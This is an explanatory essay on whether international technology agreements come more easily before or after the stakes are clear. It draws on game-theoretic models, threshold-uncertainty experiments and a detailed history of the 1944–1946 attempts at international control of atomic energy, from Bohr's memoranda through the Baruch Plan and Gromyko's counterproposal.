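# Are technology agreements easier to reach before or after the stakes become concrete?

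## What "before" and "after" mean

A technology agreement is a rule that governments, or sometimes researchers, use to limit the development, testing or use of a technology. Governments have negotiated agreements on technologies such as nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, and are now negotiating over artificial intelligence. People who study these negotiations disagree about when they are most likely to succeed. Some argue that states should agree early, before anyone can tell who will gain from the technology. Others argue that states accept limits only once they clearly see the danger.

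Two episodes from the nuclear age show why the disagreement is hard to settle. Before anyone had stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries promised in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 not to do so. In 1946, a year after an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, the United Nations considered the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, as Trager recalls in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), would not agree to strict monitoring and sanctions, and the plan failed. On the face of it, states agreed when the stakes were hypothetical and failed to agree when they were concrete.

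But by 1967 the danger of nuclear weapons was at least as clear as it had been in 1946. The orbital ban seems to have been easier to reach because neither superpower gave up much by it. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a short history printed with the treaty's text, notes that the American ambassador had stated in 1963 that his country had no intention of putting such weapons in orbit. In 1946, the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so any rule would have burdened them unequally. The orbital ban came after the danger was clear, but before a ban would have required either side to give up much.

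### Three unknowns

The word "stakes" therefore covers at least three things: how much harm the technology could do and how likely that harm is, which countries or firms gain or lose from the technology or from limits on it, and what a party gives up by accepting limits. The stakes are concrete once governments have reasonable answers on all three, which they rarely get at the same time.

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) follows civil nuclear power from the 1950s, when the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union deployed the first pressurised water reactors. It was clear from the start who held the technology, but the danger took decades to become clear. Early proposals for getting rid of the waste included launching it into the Sun. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 sped up rule-making, and within a year states had adopted two new treaties, one on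 giving early notice of an accident and one on helping the country that suffers it.

Restraint became easier in one way and harder in another. Enthusiasts had promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and as that promise faded, countries had less to lose by doing without reactors. Meanwhile, the industry had grown close links with armed forces, funding agencies and universities, and governments had created international bodies partly to promote it. Scholars call this growth of investment, habits and institutions around a technology lock-in, and it makes restraint harder over time. Rabitz argues that lock-in explains why the nuclear safety rules became more binding over the years without changing much in substance.

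If anyone had written a strict treaty on reactor safety in 1960, it would have come before the danger was concrete but rather late in terms of who stood to gain. Some of that was still unknown, because knowing who owns a technology differs from knowing who will end up profiting from it. South Korea, for example, acquired nuclear power only after the late 1960s and is now among the handful of countries that rely on it heavily. Rabitz argues that national capacities are most unequal when a technology is new and even out as it spreads, which makes early agreement harder. Advocates of early agreement point out that nobody yet knows who the winners will be, and both points can hold for the same technology in the same year.

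### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the best-known early statement of the timing problem in 1980, calling it the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, a society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are visible, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In terms of the unknowns above, knowledge of the danger improves while restraint becomes harder, and a government may never have both good information and an easy remedy.

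Collingridge drew mainly on the 1960s and 1970s, on nuclear power and the big sources of air and water pollution, together with the history of the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests his argument against the following forty years and rejects its extreme version, which implies that nobody can ever regulate a technology well. Rich democracies cut a great deal of pollution even as their industries grew. One reason regulation can work is that a new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine still emits familiar pollutants, and a regulator who understands them need not wait for experience with the engine. Another reason is that engineers can build in caution from the start, as they did in civil aviation with redundant safety systems and standard designs.

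The article counts even nuclear power, Collingridge's strongest example, among the successes. It puts the deaths from Chernobyl at roughly 35 soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected from later cancers, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power stations in the United States in 2010 alone. Experience can evidently make a danger look smaller as well as larger. Governments still concluded their two treaties within a year of Chernobyl, which suggests that a vivid accident influences them more than a death rate does.

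Much of Collingridge's other work is about ways around the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers engage with it far less than they cite the dilemma itself. He advised societies to keep several technical options open so that they depend on none of them, and to prefer technologies whose faults people can find and correct cheaply. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few huge plants.

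The dilemma, though, describes a society trying to control its own technology and leaves out rival states. A government may fully understand a danger and still refuse a limit because it expects another country to gain from its restraint. Diplomats often spend their time on how gains and losses are distributed, which the dilemma hardly addresses. For this reason, Rabitz extends Collingridge's idea to relations between states and reaches the gloomier conclusion that rivalry and uncertainty weaken early agreements, while lock-in limits what late ones can change.

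### What counts as an agreement

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty, in the broad sense, as a written agreement between states or international organisations that creates rights and duties under international law. A document's title does not normally determine whether it is a treaty, so conventions, charters, protocols and agreements can all be treaties. A framework convention is a general treaty with few duties, and a protocol to it is a later treaty that adds specific limits. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits to the ozone convention that states had adopted in Vienna in 1985.

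A declaration is often not legally binding, and governments may choose the word for that reason. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, set out aspirations. But the Joint Declaration of 1984, in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong, is a treaty, so whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended. Resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly can also express a commitment. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit began as a resolution in October 1963, when the Assembly unanimously called on all states not to place them there.

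Scientists sometimes make rules with no government involved. As Russo recounts in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, a method for recombinant DNA, which splices together genetic material from different organisms, appeared in 1973, and a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg soon called for a temporary international halt to the research. A voluntary rule like this needs no legislation and can start at once, but it has no legal force and reaches only the people who choose to follow it. It still belongs in the comparison because the question is whether people agreed to hold back and then did.

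Treaties are slower because they pass through several stages. Negotiators settle a text, and governments sign it. If a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the country to the treaty's duties, but it does oblige the government to act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the time between signing and ratifying allows it to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The treaty enters into force, binding the states that have ratified it, when it meets the condition set in its text.

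The Outer Space Treaty shows the sequence. The General Assembly commended the finished text on 19 December 1966, and governments began signing on 27 January 1967. The United States Senate gave its consent on 25 April, and the president ratified on 24 May. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by five governments, including the American, British and Soviet ones. Seven others had deposited their ratifications by mid-July, but the treaty entered into force only when those three governments had all done so, on 10 October.

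One could therefore date this agreement to 1963, 1966 or 1967. For a question about timing, the most useful date is when governments settled the main bargain, because that is when they had to weigh the danger, the distribution and the cost. The later dates mostly show who was willing to commit to that bargain.

### Three tests of success

Reaching an agreement is too low a standard, because any text would meet it, as Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013) observe in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, sets a higher standard for climate treaties, which also applies to other subjects. A treaty must do all three of the following: get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially. For a technology agreement, this means asking whether the parties that mattered joined, whether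 the rule required them to give anything up, and whether they followed it.

Hovi and colleagues point out that the number of members in an agreement matters less than their share of the problem. The twenty large economies of the G20 produced about 80 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions when the paper was written, and Liechtenstein's signature had no effect on the climate. For a weapon, the parties that matter are the states able to build it, and they also have to stay in the agreement. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, but withdrew in 2011.

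The verdict changes most often when we ask whether the parties gave something up. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this depth, which they define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They describe a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She doesn't consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, so perfect compliance may mean only that they chose an easy one.

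Barrett's example is the climate framework convention of 1992. Only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia were not members in 2008, and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. Meeting one test can also make it harder to meet another. After the United States announced that it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb as a condition of ratifying. The concession kept both countries in the treaty but reduced its effect.

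Depth is hard to measure for early agreements, which matter most here. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty's requirements with conditions when the parties signed, or with the trend up to that point. That works for tariffs and pollution. But if nobody has built a weapon yet, the present level is zero and there is no trend, so every early ban looks empty on this measure. Some may be empty, while others may have ruled out something that states would have wanted ten years later. The best available evidence is indirect: whether any government had plans or a budget for what it renounced, and whether anyone tried to reopen the ban once the technology became practical.

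### The choice of cases

The cases are nuclear weapons, Antarctica, outer space, the deep seabed, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer, human cloning and a century of weapons bans. They are well documented and include early and late attempts, treaties and voluntary rules, and successes and failures, but they are not a random sample. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has listed about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. Some of the restraint had little to do with treaties. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes strategically promising technologies that went unbuilt although many contemporaries had thought them inevitable.

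A more serious difficulty is that some cases leave no agreement to study. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complain in *International Nonregimes* that research on international agreements looks almost entirely at subjects on which states reached one, and so has no control group. When they wrote, there was no treaty on small arms, tactical nuclear weapons or deforestation. Scholars had credited expert networks with a critical part in creating environmental treaties, but such networks were just as active on coral reefs, where no treaty followed.

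The historical record probably makes early agreement look easier than it is. Historians write books about states' failures to agree after a disaster, but they often have nothing to write about when a delegate proposes limits on a little-known technology and nobody takes up the idea. Early successes like the Outer Space Treaty are still remembered decades later, so a count of known cases includes them but misses most of the early failures.

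## Why early or late timing could help: the theories

The known cases leave out most early failures, so counting them cannot settle whether timing made the difference. It helps to know first how timing could matter. One small example covers most of the theories. Two countries are considering a ban on a new technology. The ban's drawbacks amount to 4 for each country, in whatever unit they use to weigh gains against losses, and the ban works only if both sign.

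### A ban between two countries

Suppose a ban on a technology would cost each of two countries 4 and bring a benefit of 10 to one and 2 to the other, with even odds as to which. Before they know which will benefit more, each expects a benefit of 6 and a net gain of 2, so both sign. Once they know, one country would gain 6 from the ban, but the other would lose 2 and refuses to sign. The winner can save the ban with a side payment, which is money, technology or a concession on another matter that makes up for the other's loss. It has to offer at least 2 and could offer up to 6 without ending up worse off. The ban's total benefit is unchanged, but the countries now have to bargain over the size of the side payment.

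Now suppose that the two countries are in the same position, and that nobody knows whether the technology is dangerous. It has a one-in-ten chance of doing each country 20 of harm, and otherwise it is harmless. A ban would spare each country an expected harm of 2 (a tenth of 20) but leave it 4 worse off in other ways, so neither signs. If an experiment or a small accident then confirms the danger, the ban would spare each country 20, and both sign. In this case, waiting helps, as long as the proof comes before the harm.

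While governments wait, though, firms and armies build on the technology. If this lock-in has raised the cost of the ban from 4 to 25 by the time the danger is certain, each country would bear a cost of 25 to avoid a harm of 20, and the deal falls through again. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and on these numbers refusing the ban is the better choice for each government both early and late. Holding off lock-in would preserve a one-in-ten chance of a ban that leaves each country 16 better off, so each should be willing to accept a cost of up to 1.6 to do it. A temporary halt or a cap on scale may cost that little when a full ban does not.

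### The veil of uncertainty

The case for agreeing before anyone knows the winners goes back to Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who wrote about constitutions in 1985. People who choose a lasting rule cannot tell how it will affect them years later, so they tend to prefer one they could live with in any position. Brennan and Buchanan called this the "veil of uncertainty", adapting the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls asked readers to imagine not knowing their place in society, but the uncertainty Brennan and Buchanan described is real. In 1994, the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to environmental treaties and argued that uncertainty can make them easier to conclude.

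Kolstad's (2005) *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* points out that none of these writers offered a formal model. In his model, two countries share a pollution problem. Each benefits from every unit of pollution that either of them cuts, at a rate that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the cost of cutting rises with the square of the amount. The treaty that is best for the two together may leave one of them worse off than no treaty. Kolstad measures the difficulty of agreeing by the side payment needed to win that country over, because he reasons that governments find such payments hard to make.

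If the countries have equal costs and do not yet know their rates, neither needs a payment to join the treaty. Once they know, a country loses from the treaty whenever the other's rate is more than about 1.4 times its own, because it must make large cuts mostly for the other's benefit. With random rates, that happens about seven times in ten. But uncertainty about rates does not offset a large, known difference in costs. If one country can cut pollution for less than half of what it costs the other, the best treaty gives it most of the work, and it needs a payment even before either country knows its rate.

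In 1998 the economists Na and Shin modelled three countries, any one of which could benefit from a treaty between the other two without joining it. This is impossible with only two countries. In their model, members choose the emissions cuts that are best for the members as a group, while an outsider cuts only as much as suits itself. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Na and Shin found that all three countries join if they negotiate before they know who will benefit most, but never all join if they negotiate afterwards.

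In an example with three countries, each unit of cuts, whoever makes it, is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. Each country's cost is half the square of its own cut. A treaty among all three requires each to cut 6 units, or 18 in total. Before the countries learn which value is theirs, each expects a unit to be worth 2, so it expects a benefit of 36 and a cost of 18, for a net gain of 18. It would also expect 18 if it left, because the others would cut less but it would save most of its costs. The model assumes that an indifferent country stays, so the full treaty only just holds. Once the countries learn their values, the country with a value of 1 would have a benefit and a cost of 18 each under the treaty, for a net gain of zero, compared with 10.5 outside. It leaves, the other two cannot sustain a treaty either, and total cuts fall from 18 units to 6.

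*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2012) allows for any number of countries and varies what they learn. With four or more countries, three join behind the veil, but only the two with the most to gain join once everyone knows the rates. The veil still helps, but in a world of nearly 200 countries, a treaty with three members is not much better than one with two. Three also join if countries sign up first and learn their rates before they set their cuts. That resembles a framework convention followed by a protocol, except that members in the model always do what is best for the group, while real governments can refuse to sign the protocol.

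Much of the effect of timing depends on what is uncertain. If countries do not know how large the benefit of cuts is, but know it will be the same for all of them, three join whether they negotiate before or after they find out. Finding out first still improves the treaty, because members no longer cut too much or too little. In the two-country example, confirming the danger led the countries to agree to a ban they had refused, because a ban is all or nothing and they could not start with a small cut.

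Side payments weaken the case for the veil further. In the three-country case with rates of 1, 2 and 3, the full treaty is worth 54 in total, which covers the 51 the countries would together need to stay in. With nine or more countries, side payments attract more members once everyone knows the rates than the veil did, and with ten or more the countries are also better off overall. Without a treaty, countries that differ widely waste a lot, because the keenest make expensive cuts while the others leave cheap ones undone. Treaty members save money by dividing the cuts more efficiently, and side payments let them share the savings.

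Finus and Pintassilgo conclude that the veil of uncertainty is most likely to help when countries are more uncertain about who will gain than about the total gain. The argument for early agreement therefore depends heavily on side payments being hard to arrange.

### What each country hides

Deals between winners and losers are hard to arrange partly because the winner may not be able to tell who the losers are. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, studies a version of this problem. A state's outside option is what it can fall back on if an agreement collapses. Far-reaching agreements weaken this option because, for example, a country that has closed an industry cannot quickly reopen it. Some countries become much more dependent on the agreement than others, and their partners can take advantage by demanding new terms.

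Suppose a far-reaching agreement is worth 4 to two states together, but if it later collapsed, one would lose 1 and the other 7. Preserving it is then worth 12 to the pair, 4 in gains and 8 in avoided losses. In Urpelainen's model they split that evenly, which leaves the sturdy state, which would lose only 1, with 5 and the vulnerable one with minus 1. If both knew which state was which, an advance payment of slightly more than 1 to the vulnerable state would make the agreement worthwhile for both. But if only the state itself knows how vulnerable it is, a sturdy state does best to claim that it is vulnerable too. It then avoids paying a vulnerable partner and collects a payment from a sturdy one. Any compensation creates this temptation, so states that differ in vulnerability settle for a shallower agreement, even if the deeper one would bring large gains and the payment would cost nothing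 to arrange.

Urpelainen's examples include a European project to build a fighter aircraft, which ran from 1983 to 1985. West Germany demanded an equal partnership with France. The French feared that the West Germans would learn enough to sell their own fighters in the Third World. France would not accept an equal partnership without a substantial side payment, and the project failed.

In the veil models, all countries lack the same information. When each state instead knows its own position but not the other's, the uncertainty only makes agreement harder. Urpelainen expects this problem to be worse when states first negotiate on a subject than after several rounds of dealings, which is a reason to expect deeper agreements later.

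### Agreeing once the danger is clear

The economist Richard Cooper reached the opposite view from Young's after studying a century of public health agreements. According to Kolstad, Cooper concluded in 1989 that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the costs are real and the benefits uncertain.

Experiments allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can change only what people know. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students play a game in groups of ten about avoiding a climate catastrophe. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at one euro each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost 15 euros. Players announced non-binding pledges before they bought. Some groups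 knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, while others knew only that the number would fall in a range averaging 150. There were ten groups of each kind.

| Chips needed | Groups (of 10) certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

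The drop comes at a range about 16 chips wide, as Barrett and Dannenberg predicted. When a group is on course for the top of the range, where everyone is safe, a player's last chip costs her 95 cents after she gets 5 cents back. If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding that chip adds a one-in-ten chance of losing 15 euros, an expected loss of 1.50 euros, so she contributes it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only 75 cents, so she keeps her money. The other players reason the same way, and the group falls short.

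Players in this game did not know how much effort would avert the loss. Earlier research had found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. Governments may therefore need to know how much restraint would keep them safe, in addition to having proof that a technology is dangerous. That is probably easier to say for an outright ban than for a limit on numbers.

In real negotiations, knowledge of the stakes tends to arrive partway through. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game that included this feature, played by 240 people in groups of six. Each player had 40 dollars and lost 90 per cent of whatever was left if the group's contributions fell short of a target. Some groups knew that the target was 120 dollars, and 90 per cent of them raised that much. Other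 groups knew only that it lay between 0 and 240 dollars, and 30 per cent of them raised 120. The remaining groups started with the same wide range but received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed it. Among these, 40 per cent raised 120 dollars when the new range was 84 to 156, and 70 per cent did when it was 108 to 132. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance.

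The same researchers later tested a warning that brought worse news. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes an experiment in which 750 people played in groups of five, with 200 tokens per group. Halfway through, some groups learned that the expected target had risen from 100 tokens to 150. They then contributed more, but only 28 per cent of the groups with a vague warning and 36 per cent of those with a precise one reached 150. Groups that had faced an uncertain target averaging 150 from the start did about as well, at 28 per cent. A group on course for 100 tokens had contributed 50 when the warning came, so it could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

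Higher costs made groups less likely to succeed even without uncertainty. All groups succeeded when they knew from the start that they needed 100 tokens, but only 64 per cent did when they knew they needed 150. This is the closest these experiments come to lock-in, where the danger is clear but the remedy has become expensive. The experiments cannot test the veil of uncertainty, because all the players start with the same money and face the same penalty, so there are no winners and losers to discover.

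### Rabitz: rules that harden without changing

Rabitz describes the obstacles to early and late agreement as a single sequence. When a technology is new, governments do not know what effects it will have, or whether it will work at scale or be profitable, so they struggle to decide what they want from an agreement and come to different views. The few countries that hold most of the equipment, expertise and patents also prefer rules that leave them free to act, while the rest want protection from the risks or a share of the benefits. For instance, governments with a strong industry in genetically modified crops favour rules that do not hinder exports, while those without one favour precaution. The first international rules therefore tend to be declarations, guidelines and recommendations that impose few obligations.

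As knowledge grows and the technology spreads, both obstacles shrink and states become able to accept binding rules. But by then lock-in has grown, and the weak early rules have become part of it. When negotiators write a treaty, they build on the existing guidelines instead of starting afresh, so the rules become legally binding but no stricter, as with nuclear safety. Rabitz allows for exceptions. Unequal states can still reach an ambitious agreement if they trade concessions on unrelated matters, which amounts to a side payment.

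Rabitz and the supporters of the veil make opposite claims about the early years because they assume different kinds of ignorance. In the models of Na and Shin and of Finus and Pintassilgo, every country knows equally little and has the same expectations. In Rabitz's account, governments know different things and start with unequal capacities, so some can already guess that they will gain. Both accounts may be right about different technologies, so a negotiator would need to know whether anyone has a lead yet.

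Rabitz illustrates the early stage with synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. States reviewing the treaty that bans biological weapons have discussed the subject without setting specific rules. The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have adopted non-binding decisions that mostly repeat what they had already agreed. Rabitz attributes this to his two obstacles. Experts still disagree on how to distinguish synthetic biology from older genetic engineering, and its commercial value is speculative. China and a handful of industrialised countries do most of the research. Poorer countries ask for access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has avoided rules that would affect its companies' patents or subject the companies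 to demanding risk assessments.

All of this fits the first half of the theory. It cannot test the second half, because Rabitz finds no lock-in in synthetic biology so far and only forecasts that the weak rules will gradually harden. But governments would also write weak rules if they thought the danger too unlikely to justify strict ones, like the two countries facing a one-in-ten chance of harm. Rabitz answers that stricter rules would bring everyone larger gains, from both safety and shared technology, but he relies on other scholars' analyses of what such rules might achieve. A strict treaty on synthetic biology in the next few years, while research is still so concentrated, would be evidence against his explanation.

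### What to look for in the cases

If the veil of uncertainty makes early agreement possible, we would expect states to agree while nobody can tell who will profit, and talks to become harder soon after a discovery or invention makes that clear. Later agreements should include side payments to the losers. It would weaken the theory if governments signed early even though they could already name the winners, because something else must have persuaded them. It would also weaken the theory if they quarreled over the profits from something that nobody could yet build or extract.

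If knowledge of the danger drives agreement, governments should sign soon after an accident, a test or a scientific finding, and those that had refused should agree even though their own prospects of profit have not changed. The experiments suggest this should happen more readily when scientists can say how much restraint is enough. It would count against this view if every government acknowledged a danger but none would limit it, or if governments set strict limits on a danger that was still a guess.

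How much states must give up could explain both the early and the late successes. Perhaps states agree, early or late, when they have no programme to cancel or have a substitute at hand. If so, timing matters mainly because it changes how much they must give up, and the successful agreements should be the ones in which the parties gave up little, whatever they knew about the danger or who stood to gain.

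Rabitz describes a tendency, so a single exception does not refute his theory. Several strict treaties from a technology's early years would refute it, unless each depended on an exchange of unrelated concessions. Late treaties that forced an established industry to change course would be equally strong evidence against it.

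## Nuclear weapons, 1944 to 1949: the failed plans for international control

Proposals for international control of nuclear weapons came in 1944, while the bomb was still a secret project, and again in 1946, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with it. The weapon and the main governments were the same both times, so the two attempts can be used to roughly compare early and late negotiation, although the early proposal never became an offer to the Soviet Union.

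### Bohr's proposal of 1944

In the autumn of 1943, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark to England, where the British government told him about the joint American-British project to build an atomic bomb, which was already well advanced. In a memorandum of July 1944, he argued that unless governments agreed in good time on how to control the new material, any "temporary advantage, however great" might matter less than "a perpetual menace to human security". *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), his open letter to the United Nations, quotes the memorandum.

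Bohr wanted an early approach to Moscow because he expected the wartime alliance to give way to an arms race. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists and was sure that, as things stood, the alliance would break up once peace came. Bohr thought that if the allies consulted one another while they were still fighting on the same side, the talks would create some of the trust that any later agreement would need.

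His memorandum called for a full exchange of information and a guarantee of common security. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these early plans, that the memorandum did not explain how countries would check on each other, in what order they would act, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. A second memorandum, in March 1945, filled some of these gaps. It proposed that every major technical enterprise, civilian or military, be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts recommend changes to the rules as the technology developed.

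Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and he left the second meeting believing he had made an impression. On 19 September the two leaders agreed on a short note about "tube alloys", the project's code name. In that note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they decided against telling the world about the project with a view to an agreement. They planned to keep developing it together after Japan's defeat, and called for enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

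Roosevelt did not consult his own experts either. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944, Atomic Archive), Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told his colleague James Conant that he was "much disturbed" to learn that the president had negotiated with Churchill without the advisers who had studied the question. Five days later the two men sent their own analysis to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. They thought other countries could catch up within four years and warned that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. They proposed sharing all the science, though not the details of manufacture, and creating an international organisation whose inspectors could enter laboratories, factories and military sites anywhere. According to OSTI, the U.S. Department of Energy's scientific information office, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

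Secrecy therefore kept the offer from reaching Moscow, but news of the bomb got there anyway. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to the American project with the British team, was passing information to the Soviet Union. Stalin could learn that his allies were building the weapon and that they had chosen not to tell him.

By 1945 some of the scientists were debating when to demonstrate the bomb to the world. A letter that accompanied a petition to the president, now in the UC San Diego Library, describes two views. Those who thought a deal with Russia would be easier later might want to postpone the demonstration, while others feared that delay would make Russia and other countries distrustful.

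### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

American policy changed quickly after Hiroshima. Stimson had earlier wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its political system in exchange for atomic information. In September 1945 he dropped that demand in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) and urged Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, to approach Moscow. In December the Soviet Union agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

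According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the U.S. Congress, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a condition the other wanted in the commission's founding terms. The Americans wanted the commission to work in stages, completing one before starting the next. The Soviets wanted it to answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The worst disputes that followed were about the stages and the veto.

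The American plan came from five consultants, including Oppenheimer, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. They reported to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the premise that inspection alone would fail, because making reactor fuel and making bombs involve most of the same steps. An inspector at a uranium plant would have to guess what its owners intended.

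The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own every uranium and thorium mine, refine the ore, run the plants that produced bomb material, and do the research on explosives. Countries could keep their own laboratories and power stations, which the Authority would license and inspect. Any uranium mine a government opened for itself would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. The Authority's researchers would also stay ahead of everyone else's, so its inspectors would recognise new dangers and could offer useful advice to the countries they visited.

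The consultants also planned for a breakdown. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries in what the report called a "strategic balance", so that if each government seized the plants on its own soil, none would gain a decisive lead. The consultants estimated that a country that seized a plant would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. The other members would have that year to respond, probably by going to war with conventional weapons.

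The plan's weakest technical point was the fuel for national power stations. The Authority was to "denature" it by mixing in another isotope so that nobody could easily make it explode. The report admitted that a determined country could undo this with a large effort. Other scientists criticised the idea within weeks, and it never proved practical. The report also left open when the United States would stop making bombs and what would happen to those it already had.

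### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals. The version he presented to the commission on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority but left most mining and refining to private companies, which the Authority would license and inspect.

Baruch's main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which he proposed no country should be able to veto. The consultants had left out enforcement because, according to the Department of Energy's OSTI, they did not want to imply distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought the warning period might be as short as three months, too short for a long debate. His veto proposal reversed American policy, since the United States had insisted on a veto in the United Nations Charter so that nobody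 could send its forces to war without its consent.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought Baruch's demand to remove the veto over punishments was worthless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. But Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control at the State Department, concluded that the demand let Soviet diplomats oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because they could argue about the veto instead of control.

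### Gromyko's counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946). Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. A system of control would follow once the ban was agreed. Gromyko proposed one committee to work out methods of control and another to organise the exchange of scientific information.

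In a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the American embassy in Moscow called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and argued that it obscured the basic issue, inspection. In July Gromyko told the commission that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He argued that only cooperation among countries could guarantee control, according to *Atomic Energy*, a news report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive.

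The Soviet Union formally softened its position in the autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by David Holloway, published by the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October, a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November, Molotov suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. Holloway doubts that either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible. He thinks they needed a reasonable-sounding alternative so that the United States would not gain politically from its monopoly.

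### Who would go first

The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but they disagreed about the order of the steps toward it, which would determine who was vulnerable if the process stopped halfway.

| Plan | Step | Who carried the risk |
|---|---|---|
| American | 1. The Authority surveys uranium and thorium around the world | The Soviet Union, which reveals its resources while the United States keeps its bombs |
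| American | 2. The Authority takes over mines and plants, and the United States releases information as each stage requires | Both: the Soviet Union gives up its own route to a bomb, and the United States loses some of its lead in knowledge |
| American | 3. The United States gives up its bombs, on a date still to be settled | The United States, though the Authority now controls the other routes to a bomb |
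| Soviet | 1. Every country bans the production and use of atomic weapons | The United States, the only country with production to stop |
| Soviet | 2. Countries destroy their bombs within three months | The United States, which loses its counterweight to the larger Soviet army |
| Soviet | 3. Governments set up a system of control | The United States, which has already disarmed and cannot yet check what others are doing |

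Wallace compared the American plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and uranium supplies. The Soviet Union had to show both at the start, and the United States would then decide whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could stop after the survey, having learned a great deal and given up little.

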